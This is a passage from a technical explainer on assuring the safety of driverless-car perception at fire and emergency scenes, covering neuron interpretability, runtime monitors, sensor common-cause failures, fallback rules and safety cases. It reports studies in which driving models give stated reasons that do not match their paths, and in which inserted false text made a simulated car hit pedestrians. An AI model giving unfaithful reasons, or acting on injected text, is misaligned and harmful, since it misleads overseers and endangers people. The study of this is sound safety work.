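$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

and runs the rest of the network. If the network uses the feature, the scores of fire engines should fall while those of ordinary lorries stay about the same. Switching the feature on, by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations for a plain lorry, should make the network treat the lorry more like a fire engine. The researcher should also repeat both tests with random directions, because almost any damage to a layer can lower scores.

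Testers can use a feature that passes to predict failures. Suppose $a\cdot v$ is high for fire engines seen from behind but drops sharply as they turn sideways, even though the detector still finds all of them in the test frames. The detector may then be relying on something else to detect the sideways ones, perhaps their beacons, so a tester would want to stage a sideways engine with its beacons off.

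Researchers have disputed for years whether single neurons are good candidates for such features. They had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to re-express the first network's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any time. This adds another source of error, because the features come from the second network rather than the one being explained.

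In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit in the image network InceptionV1 that researchers took as the standard example of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion mostly to design flaws and weak tools.

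The essay also reports that, across a 300-fold range of sizes, networks with fewer neurons used coarser categories rather than mixing unrelated things. A smaller network, for example, had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had several. A detector small enough to run quickly in a car might therefore have a clear "large vehicle" neuron but none for fire engines. An engineer could understand every neuron in it and still find no emergency-vehicle feature to test, though it would be useful to know the feature was missing.

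Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Other groups have reached similar conclusions about language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a computation in terms of neurons takes no more units than describing it in terms of sparse-autoencoder features.

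*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it contributed the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

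Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant result for safety in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, because they tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons fire. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A tester could do the same with a perception network by generating the scene that most strongly activates a neuron and checking whether the scene matches the neuron's description.

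Predicting what a whole network will do takes more than predicting that a neuron will fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came closer to predicting the network's behaviour by choosing neurons for practical tasks. Turning these neurons up or down steered a model about as well as methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. An engineer who has labelled frames of fire scenes may therefore get a better fire alarm by training a classifier on them than by finding the right neuron.

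### From language models to driving detectors

Most of these results concern text, and none of the studies examined a driving detector. Cammarata's InceptionV1 result is the closest, but InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories. A driving network must also estimate distances, combine camera data with lidar and radar, and follow objects over time. Some of this processing may not divide into concepts with names. For example, a neuron that helps correct a distance estimate for the slope of the road might be harder to describe than one that responds to fire engines.

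*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that neurons explained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, less fully and less clearly than principal components did. Principal components are the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activations. AlexNet lacks the later improvements that Cammarata credits for readable neurons, so both findings could be right. If so, a developer can't assume that a detector's neurons are readable without checking that particular design.

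Larger networks are also harder to explain because an engineer has far more neurons to read for each output, even if every neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models must keep active to stay almost as accurate. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

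A deeper problem for emergency scenes is that researchers describe a neuron based on the inputs on which they have watched it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, stresses the choice of inputs. Someone who watches a neuron during ordinary traffic may correctly describe it as responding to brake lights, but at a fire scene it might also respond to flares, which the description would omit. Analysts therefore need frames from emergency scenes, or good simulations of them, as much as testers do.

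### Cars that give reasons in words

Some newer driving networks appear to avoid these difficulties by generating their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera frames and produces a short text about the scene and a path for the car. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, generates a four-part rationale before the path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a sentence that links a decision to its cause, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red."

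Developers usually begin by training such a model to imitate examples. Let $x$ be the camera frames and other inputs, $c$ the reference text and $a$ the recorded path. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\ell=-\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(a\mid c,x)$$

The two terms reward the right text and the right path, respectively, but nothing in the formula makes the model use the text to choose the path. If the frames are enough to predict the path, the model can make the second term small while ignoring $c$. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes some designs that produce the text and the path from shared visual features, without an explicit link from one to the other. One reason is that long texts take too much time to generate in a moving car.

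A second stage of training, by reinforcement learning, can reward agreement between the text and the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward of roughly this form, where $o$ is what the model observes, $z$ its text and $\hat a$ its chosen path:

$$r=\log p(\hat a\mid o,z)-\log p(\hat a\mid o)$$

The reward is positive if the text makes the model more confident in its own path. A model could earn it with a false reason and a bad path, as long as the two matched. Rewarding good driving alone doesn't solve the problem either. Foutter and colleagues evaluated Alpamayo models and found that reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

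### Changing the words and watching the path

To test whether a model's text affects its driving, researchers replace the text and keep everything else the same. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber with three models in the CARLA simulator. They first reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure, and the planned path didn't change at all, so the procedure itself had no effect.

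The stated intention of ORION, an open research model, matched its driving on 74% to 100% of the road in every kind of scene, because both followed from the same pictures. This made ORION look the most trustworthy at first, but the meaning of its text had little to do with the text's effect on the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that had accompanied braking on an empty road, it shortened the planned movement over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same text with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened the movement by 0.43 metres, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

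Alpamayo 1.5 matched less well but did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. When the text mentioned a pedestrian on an empty road, the car travelled 15 metres less in about six seconds than it otherwise would have. Text about a car ahead reduced that distance by 20 metres.

That responsiveness can also be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted a false message that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the message, the car had stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. These results suggest that a car given such a message is more likely to hit a firefighter standing beside a fire engine than a fire engine blocking the lane.

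Nguyen and colleagues warn that Alpamayo, which NVIDIA trained on real roads, probably relied on the text more than usual because the simulated pictures were unfamiliar. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real driving instead. For each scene, they subtracted the effect of a rewording that kept the meaning, to isolate the effect of changing the meaning. Rewriting the decision, for example from left to right, moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as far. Two other models, ORION and AutoVLA, generally reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the opposite meaning.

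Both studies of Alpamayo 1.5 found that the meaning of the text affects the path, but they differ on how much it matters compared with the camera images. In the simulator, false text usually overrode the sight of a pedestrian, while in recordings of real driving the images had a much larger effect than the text. A likely reason is that the text has the most influence when the images are unfamiliar or unclear. If so, smoke and darkness in emergency scenes would give the text more influence and would also be likely to make the reasons it gives false.

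Reinforcement learning may explain why Alpamayo 1.5 follows its text more closely than the earlier Alpamayo-R1, whose response in the simulator was three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues both treat R1 as a model without this training, but Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, say R1 had it. The disagreement may come from a difference between the published method and the released model. Until someone resolves it, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

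### Whether the reasons are true

Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the camera frames. When a model had given a truck as its reason, they erased the truck, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never implied that the erased object was still there, so the text depends on the picture. But the path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to move right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text described a move to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

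In unedited scenes where Alpamayo 1.5 stated a direction, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on another set of scenes. The Alpamayo figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car's starting position. A small move to the left on a road that bends right could therefore count as a contradiction.

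Yu and colleagues judged the path against the lane and found fewer contradictions. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in scenes reconstructed from real drives, and marked each by hand. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead when the car was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

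A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, though two unsafe paths came with text that was both reliable and consistent. The texts were also least reliable for the maneuvers where they would be most needed in emergency scenes. They were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and three of eight cases of yielding. Eight cases are too few to support a strong conclusion about yielding.

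Asking a model what would have happened in a different scene comes closest to the standard for a useful explanation. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions of this and other kinds about cause and effect, based on real driving scenes. Some concern things that don't affect the car yet but soon could, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. The paper also compares the models' paths with a reference for 1,000 altered scenes. Models that answered better didn't produce better paths, so a good answer from a driving model about an officer's hand signal wouldn't show that the car will obey the signal.

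### Looking inside or measuring from outside

Engineers disagree about how much these explanations matter. Some argue that nobody can trust a network in untested scenes without understanding how it works. The invented record of 3,000 emergency scenes contained only three in which an officer overruled a traffic light at night in smoke, and three successes are very weak evidence that the network handles such scenes reliably. An engineer who knew how the network recognises an officer, and how smoke affects that recognition, would have some basis for predicting what it would do in another one.

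Others reply that measured behaviour is enough, as it largely is for people. A driving examiner passes a learner after a short drive, without examining the learner's brain, and insurers set premiums from crash records. People's accounts of why they braked aren't always accurate either, but licences don't depend on them.

A short test reveals less about a detector than about a human driver. An examiner can infer a lot from a short drive because people see in much the same way, and the examiner has a lifetime's experience of how they do it. Someone who can handle a busy junction will also recognise a fire engine with its beacons on. Nobody understands detectors well enough to make similar inferences about them. Feldman and colleagues showed that a detector that finds a parked car can lose it when the beacons come on, which no examiner would think to test for.

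Explanations need testing too, which is a stronger argument for measurement. To be 95% confident that an explanation wrongly predicts the outcome of at most 1 in 1,000 emergency scenes, a developer would have to use it to predict about 3,000 of them without a mistake. Those tests would also give the developer 3,000 direct measurements of the detector, which might make the explanation unnecessary. The explanation would still be useful if it also held for other kinds of scene, but confirming that would require testing those scenes too.

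For now, the case for measurement is stronger, because none of the methods described here has a record of predicting a driving detector's failures. Explanations are already useful for deciding what to measure. A developer with 1,000 staged scenes to run could choose half at random and half using an analysis of the detector's features. If the second half produced many more failures, the developer would have good reason to use the analysis to choose more of the next 1,000.

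## Recognising unfamiliar scenes on the road and falling back

Cars will eventually meet a scene that nobody has staged, simulated or recorded, however a developer chooses the test scenes. A runtime monitor checks the perception system during driving and raises an alarm when the car should not rely on that system's output. The car can then slow down, stop or request help from a remote worker. The monitor has to raise the alarm while the car still has room to brake, and it should rarely do so in ordinary traffic.

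### Scoring unfamiliarity

Most monitors give each frame a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The cheapest score comes from the network's own confidence. If a classifier produces a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$, the monitor converts these numbers to probabilities and measures how far the largest falls short of 1:

$$u = 1-\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Treating low confidence as a warning takes almost no extra computing, but a network can be confident and wrong. If a detector misses a fire engine altogether, it draws no bounding box, so there is no confidence score to trigger a warning.

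Another score measures how far the network's internal activations $a$ for a frame lie from those for the training data. If the training activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a record of how they vary together), a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

A system can judge how unfamiliar a scene is by measuring how far the network's activations are from their usual values. For a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. PixOOD, a leading method for road scenes, applies the idea to small patches of the frame. For each of 19 classes, such as road or car, it stores 1,000 typical patches as lists of features. It combines a new patch's distance from the nearest stored patch with the network's score for that class, and flags the new patch if it fits no class.

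A monitor can also run several separately trained networks on the same frame and measure how much their outputs differ. This multiplies the computation, and networks trained on the same recordings may all miss the same truck, leaving no disagreement to measure. Comparing one network's outputs over time takes less computation. A truck detection that appears and vanishes several times in two seconds is suspicious, so this check could catch the flicker that Feldman and colleagues found under flashing beacons.

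A more direct approach is to show a vision-language model a frame and ask whether the scene is odd. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a faster version that produces a running alarm signal by measuring how closely each frame matches a phrase such as "hazard on the road".

All these scores can miss simpler faults, such as a frozen camera that keeps sending the same familiar picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends that monitors also check the sensors, the flow of data and the network's response time.

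### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A detector may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. To measure the difference between unfamiliarity and failure, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range meant for landing. The second checked simple image properties such as brightness. The third compared the detector's internal features with those from its correct detections in training.

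The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. By a strict standard, the detector was wrong on about 202 images per 1,000. The table shows the monitors' results per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 46 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 |
| Internal features | 40 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 311 |

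Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the detector got right. Some of these rejections are reasonable, because the position check rejects images from approaches the system was never meant to handle. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

They then added fog, blur and noise to the images. In medium fog the detector was wrong on 26% of images, only slightly more than before, but the image-property monitor rejected 79%. Smoke might also make this monitor reject images whether or not the detector can cope with them. Under heavy noise the detector was wrong on 82% of images, and the feature monitor caught only about one error in 17. The feature monitor uses activations from the detector's own network, so whatever disrupts the detector can disrupt the monitor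 too.

On road images, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which part of the image is scored. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller version of PixOOD on 1,203 frames of small obstacles lying on roads. With the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the monitor wrongly flagged 1.8% of the other pixels on the road. Over the whole frame it wrongly flagged 70.5%, because it also flagged buildings, plants and sky. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.06% on another set of road obstacles, but de Martino and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks of this kind leave out everything beside the road.

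If a developer restricts the monitor to the road surface, it may miss the first unusual things in view at a fire, such as smoke over a roof or people on the verge. The smoke may also hide where the road ends.

de Martino and colleagues also made the method about 18 times faster, reaching 75 frames a second on a computer small enough for a car. That speed is for images 640 pixels wide, while the road results come from images 2,048 pixels wide. On railway scenes at the smaller size, the same type of monitor wrongly flagged 37% of pixels, so the speed and the 1.8% do not describe the same working system.

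### Asking whether the scene makes sense

Some scenes are anomalous only because they combine familiar things in unusual ways, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, showed real driving images to more than 30 vision-language models and asked each whether the scene was anomalous. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, recognised 70% of the anomalous scenes but took 25 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 750 metres.

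Brusnicki and colleagues got better results by having a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather before giving a verdict. With this step, an older Gemini model recognised 90% of odd scenes, up from 62%, but it took 18 seconds. They then trained a much smaller model on scenes labelled this way. It recognised 91% of the odd scenes and took 0.08 seconds per image, during which the car travels less than three metres.

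The small model is fast enough to be useful, but the test may overstate its performance because a Gemini model drafted the labels for both training and testing before two people corrected them. The small model had the most trouble with unusual weather and lighting, such as fog, which suggests that smoke would be difficult too.

*VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) found that general-purpose models without extra training recognised almost no collisions in dashcam video and kept outputting "Normal Driving". *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared image features directly, without a text prompt, and did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated scenes. This suggests that detecting some kinds of unusual scene may not require the language part of the model.

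A monitor can also assess what the car does instead of how strange the scene looks. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model a short clip that ended before the outcome. The model selected whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compared that action with the car's actual motion. If a charged fire hose lies across the lane, the car should stop, so driving on counts as an anomaly.

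On 235 computer-generated clips, this method caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the whole video in one step. It raised false alarms on 12% of the clips in which the car behaved correctly. A version with hand-picked cut-off times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, which are the cases that matter most for the hose. The median delay was 47 seconds, so for now the method is better suited to finding mistakes in recorded drives than to preventing them.

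### What no monitor can learn

More data will not produce a monitor that works for every kind of unfamiliar scene. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar examples from familiar ones alone unless the possible unfamiliar examples are limited in some way.

Suppose a million training frames contain no flares. Flares might be a rare part of ordinary traffic that the sample happened to miss, or they might mark a kind of scene the network can't handle. The training data would look the same in both cases, so the monitor would treat flares the same way in both and be wrong in one.

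Detecting unfamiliar images is impossible if the same image can be both familiar and unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues showed that detection can also fail when the two groups never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result by proving that a lack of overlap does not guarantee that detection can be learned, however many examples the learner draws and whatever rule it uses.

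They also proved that detection can be learned under several added conditions, one of which is a gap between the two groups. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a monitor can accept a new input $x$ only when

$$\min_i \|x-x_i\|\le\tau$$

where the $x_i$ are the training examples. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. But the number of examples it needs can be enormous, because almost every familiar scene must have a close neighbour among them.

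Developers should expect a monitor to be better at detecting fires than hand signals. A burning car looks very different from ordinary traffic, and Fang and colleagues' theory supports detection when images differ clearly in both content and style. But an officer standing in front of a red light with one arm raised may look much like a pedestrian hailing a taxi.

### One real alarm in 106

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when the scenes it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1 minute of driving in 10,000 contains an emergency scene the perception system can't handle. The monitor catches 95% of these scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes. In a million minutes there are 100 such scenes, of which it catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 minutes, so the share of alarms that are real is

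$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx\frac{1}{106}$$

A test with many odd images can overstate how often a model's alarms would be correct on the road. In the test by Brusnicki and colleagues, half of the images were odd, and 97% of the small model's alarms were correct. The model wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary images, so if only one image in 10,000 were odd, about 1 alarm in 330 would be correct.

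For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor in the example could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 10,500 ordinary minutes. A fleet can check this quickly, since about 530 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm would be enough by the zero-failure formula. The 95% detection rate is harder to check. It takes only about 60 scenes without a miss, but neither the network nor the monitor can have learned from those scenes, and a developer who uses them to improve the monitor needs new ones for the next test.

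Requiring two monitors to agree would help if their errors were independent. With the same error rates for both, they would jointly catch 90 of the 100 scenes and raise only 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. In practice, low sun or a wet road might trigger false alarms in both monitors at once.

The developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, requiring much stronger evidence for a full stop on a freeway than for slowing down. A car that slows from 30 to 25 m/s after a weak alarm shortens its stopping distance on a dry road from 90 to 65 metres, and loses very little if the alarm is false.

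### Two sensors with a shared cause

A car with several kinds of sensor does not depend only on noticing that its camera has failed. If the camera and the lidar each miss 1 fire engine in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million times. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates applies here, and a simple formula shows how much it matters. Let $p$ be each channel's miss rate and $\beta$ the share of misses that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both miss is about

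$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\beta$ at 5%, the result is about 51 in a million. The shared cause accounts for 50 of the 51, so adding a third sensor with the same weakness would hardly lower it.

Failures with a shared cause are called common-cause failures, and they can arise even when neither sensor affects the other. Suppose each sensor misses 1 fire engine in 10,000 in clear air but half of those in dense smoke, and 1 fire engine in 1,000 stands in such smoke. Both sensors then miss a quarter of the fire engines in smoke, which is 1 in 4,000 of all fire engines. Each sensor misses about 6 in 10,000 overall, so multiplying the two overall rates would wrongly give a joint miss rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

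At a smoky scene, the sensors share some weaknesses and not others.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense smoke | Can't see through it | Pulses scatter off the smoke | Little effect |
| Beacons at night | Lens flare | Little effect | No effect |
| Hose lying flat | Little contrast with a dark road | Barely rises above the road | Weak echo |
| Soot or foam on the car | Covers the lens | Covers the window | Usually a smaller effect |
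| Fire engine behind a van | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden |

In dense smoke, radar may be the only sensor that still works well, but it is best at picking out moving objects. A parked fire engine has the same speed as the signs and barriers around it, and many car radars have too little angular resolution to separate the two reliably. The flat hose is hard for all three sensors to detect, even in clear air.

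Software can also be a shared cause of failure. If one network fuses the data from all three sensors, a gap in its training data can make it miss a truck that every sensor recorded. Separate networks avoid part of this problem, but they may still have the same gaps if they were trained on the same drives.

A developer can't measure how often sensors miss the same object by comparing them with each other. If the lidar detects a truck that the camera missed, the log shows a disagreement, but if both miss it, the log shows an empty road. To find those cases, the developer needs an outside record of what was there, such as the layout of a staged scene or the fire department's log of where its engines stood.

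### A simple detector that can apply the brakes

A detector that isn't trained can't be affected by a shared gap in training data. A simple obstacle detector of this kind could work from lidar points in four steps.

1. Estimate the surface of the road.
2. Discard every point less than 20 centimetres above it.
3. Keep the points in the strip of road that the car is about to cover.
4. Brake if enough points remain in two successive scans.

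The detector doesn't classify anything, so it makes no difference whether the obstacle is a fire engine or an overturned tanker. If the laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, a fire engine ten metres long and three metres high, parked sideways 90 metres away, returns about 300 points. Engineers can read every step of the detector's method and prove that any object above a certain size that reflects enough of the beams will trigger the brakes.

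The detector's simplicity also limits it. The second step discards a flat hose, and dense smoke or steam can return enough points to stop the car. The detector also cannot interpret an officer's signals. If it shares a lidar with the learned system, a dirty lidar window affects both.

In one design, a simple detector always runs alongside the learned one, and the car brakes if either reports an obstacle. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes another design, in which a monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. If they don't, the monitor switches the car from learned perception to a processing path that uses no AI.

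If a car switches to a simple detector only after an alarm, the monitor that raises the alarm is the weak point, because the simple detector can't help until then. Suppose the learned detector misses 1 truck in 1,000 and the simple one misses 1 in 100, independently. If both run all the time, the car misses 1 in 100,000. If the car switches only after an alarm, and the monitor raises one for half of the trucks that the learned detector misses, the car still misses about 1 in 2,000.

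If both run all the time, however, the car brakes for every thick plume of steam. A developer could accept this on a slow street but require more points before the car brakes hard on a freeway. With the switching design, the car also saves the sensor data whenever it switches, so the developer can collect the unfamiliar scenes and add them to the training set.

### When the fallback gets in the way

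After the monitor raises an alarm, the car still needs a fallback manoeuvre. It must find free space at the kerb before pulling over and check for people behind it before reversing. Both depend on the perception system that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Stopping in the lane depends least on perception but is the fallback most likely to block a fire engine.

The car should therefore choose a fallback before it reaches the scene. If it slows at the first sign of smoke, it may still see the road clearly enough to turn at the next junction. Scarbro and colleagues' shield sometimes leaves a vehicle with no permitted action. They similarly propose treating this state as an early warning, and measuring before release how often it occurs.

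Remote workers can resolve some of these cases, but false alarms use up their time. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars on the road and each sends every alarm to a worker. With the error rates from the earlier example, about 30 false alarms arrive every minute, along with one real alarm every three or four minutes. If each alarm takes a minute to handle, the false ones alone keep about 30 workers busy. Because nearly every alarm is false, workers may also start to dismiss the real ones.

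Emergencies increase the load on remote workers because they affect many cars at once. If the company has 40 workers and a large fire stops 30 more cars, the ten spare workers need three minutes to clear the backlog. That is longer than the Waymo car in Austin held up the ambulance. A remote worker also sees the scene through the car's cameras, so smoke that hides the road from the car may hide it from the worker too.

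### Orders from the fire department

Fire and police crews already know where the emergency is. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives them ways to pass that knowledge on. Since 1 July 2026, a company that applies to deploy driverless cars of ordinary size has had to certify that it meets these requirements:

- Staff who know the car's situation answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
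- Crews near a car can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a voice link on the car.
- The staff can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Within two minutes of receiving an official's electronic message that marks out an area, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

The order to avoid an area lasts as long as the official specifies and doesn't depend on a detector recognising smoke. Officials presumably send such messages only for real emergencies, so the order largely avoids the false-alarm problem. It can also keep cars away from a flat hose that all their sensors would miss.

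The 30-second limit covers only answering the call, and the rules set no deadline for moving the car. The two-minute limit covers sending the direction to the fleet, not clearing the area. At 25 mph, a car travels 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that starts well outside the area could reach the fire before it receives the direction. The two minutes start only when the message arrives, and the first crew at a fire may not send it immediately because they have more urgent work than marking out an area on a map.

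A car already inside the area must get out past hoses, crews and arriving engines. For that car, and for any that arrive before the message does, safety still depends on what the perception system detects and on how the car falls back when it can't rely on that system.

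## Judging the evidence before release and after a failure

Before a driverless car is released onto roads where it may encounter a fire, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. The evidence may include a driving record, a list of simulated failures, a proof about some small images, a limit on distance errors and a false-alarm rate for the monitor. It isn't obvious how to combine these into a decision. Developers use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

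### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false. The developer breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a proof. The argument must explain why the evidence supports each smaller claim and why the smaller claims together establish the original claim.

The claim "the car responds safely to a blocked freeway lane" is too vague to test. With the figures from the earlier examples, a testable version is that the car fails at no more than 1 in 1,000 blocked lanes when driving at up to 30 m/s within its operational design domain. A developer might divide that claim as follows.

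| Claim | Allowed failures | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perception system confirms the blockage in time to stop, and doesn't lose it again | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 approaches without a failure | None of the approaches had smoke |
| Given a correct report, the planner stops the car short of the blockage or leaves the lane safely | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 simulated approaches without a failure | The simulation left out a competing duty, such as making way for an ambulance |
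| Once stopped, the car moves only when that is safe, even if a remote worker tells it to go | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 staged or logged stops without a failure | The remote workers knew which stops were tests |

The sample sizes come from the zero-failure formula. The three allowances add up to 1 in 1,000, and adding them is legitimate because

$$P(\text{any failure})\ \le\ p_1+p_2+p_3$$

whether or not the failures are independent. If the car exceeds the overall limit, at least one of the three rates must exceed its allowance, so an unsafe car would pass all three tests at most 5% of the time.

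However, the sum covers only the failures on the list. None of the three claims is about the traffic behind, so a car could satisfy them all and still brake so sharply that a lorry runs into it. Much of an assessor's work is looking for such gaps, and for reasons a claim could be false even though its evidence is genuine.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because many people assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe anyway. A developer whose vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles safely could easily make the same assumption about how they will behave at fire scenes.

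### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two standards on faults and functional insufficiencies to AI in road vehicles. The developer has to derive requirements for the network from those for the vehicle, analyse how the network could make dangerous errors, and keep checking it after release. Data sets need their own requirements, checks and maintenance, much as physical components do. The developer then has to use all this to argue that the AI system is safe enough.

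UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer must address or show to be irrelevant, and it calls for an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles.

It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its cars enter closed lanes at most once per million freeway miles. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the safety case, even if nobody was hurt.

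The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists human crews or works alongside them. The paper doesn't cover systems that fly with no human oversight. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and test the finished network on data kept out of its training.

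All of these documents leave room for statistical evidence, since nobody could assess a learned detector without it, but the developer has to justify the sample. EASA is the most mathematical. It wants a quantified bound on how much worse the network could do in service than in tests. For a finished network tested on $n$ independent new images, a standard bound is

$$R\ \le\ \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

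where $\hat R$ is the error rate in the test, $R$ is the true error rate and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 100,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the square root comes to 0.39 percentage points. That is nearly eight times the 1 in 2,000 allowed for perception in the table, so a developer with a clean record would do better to use the zero-failure formula. Both calculations also assume that the test images are like those in service.

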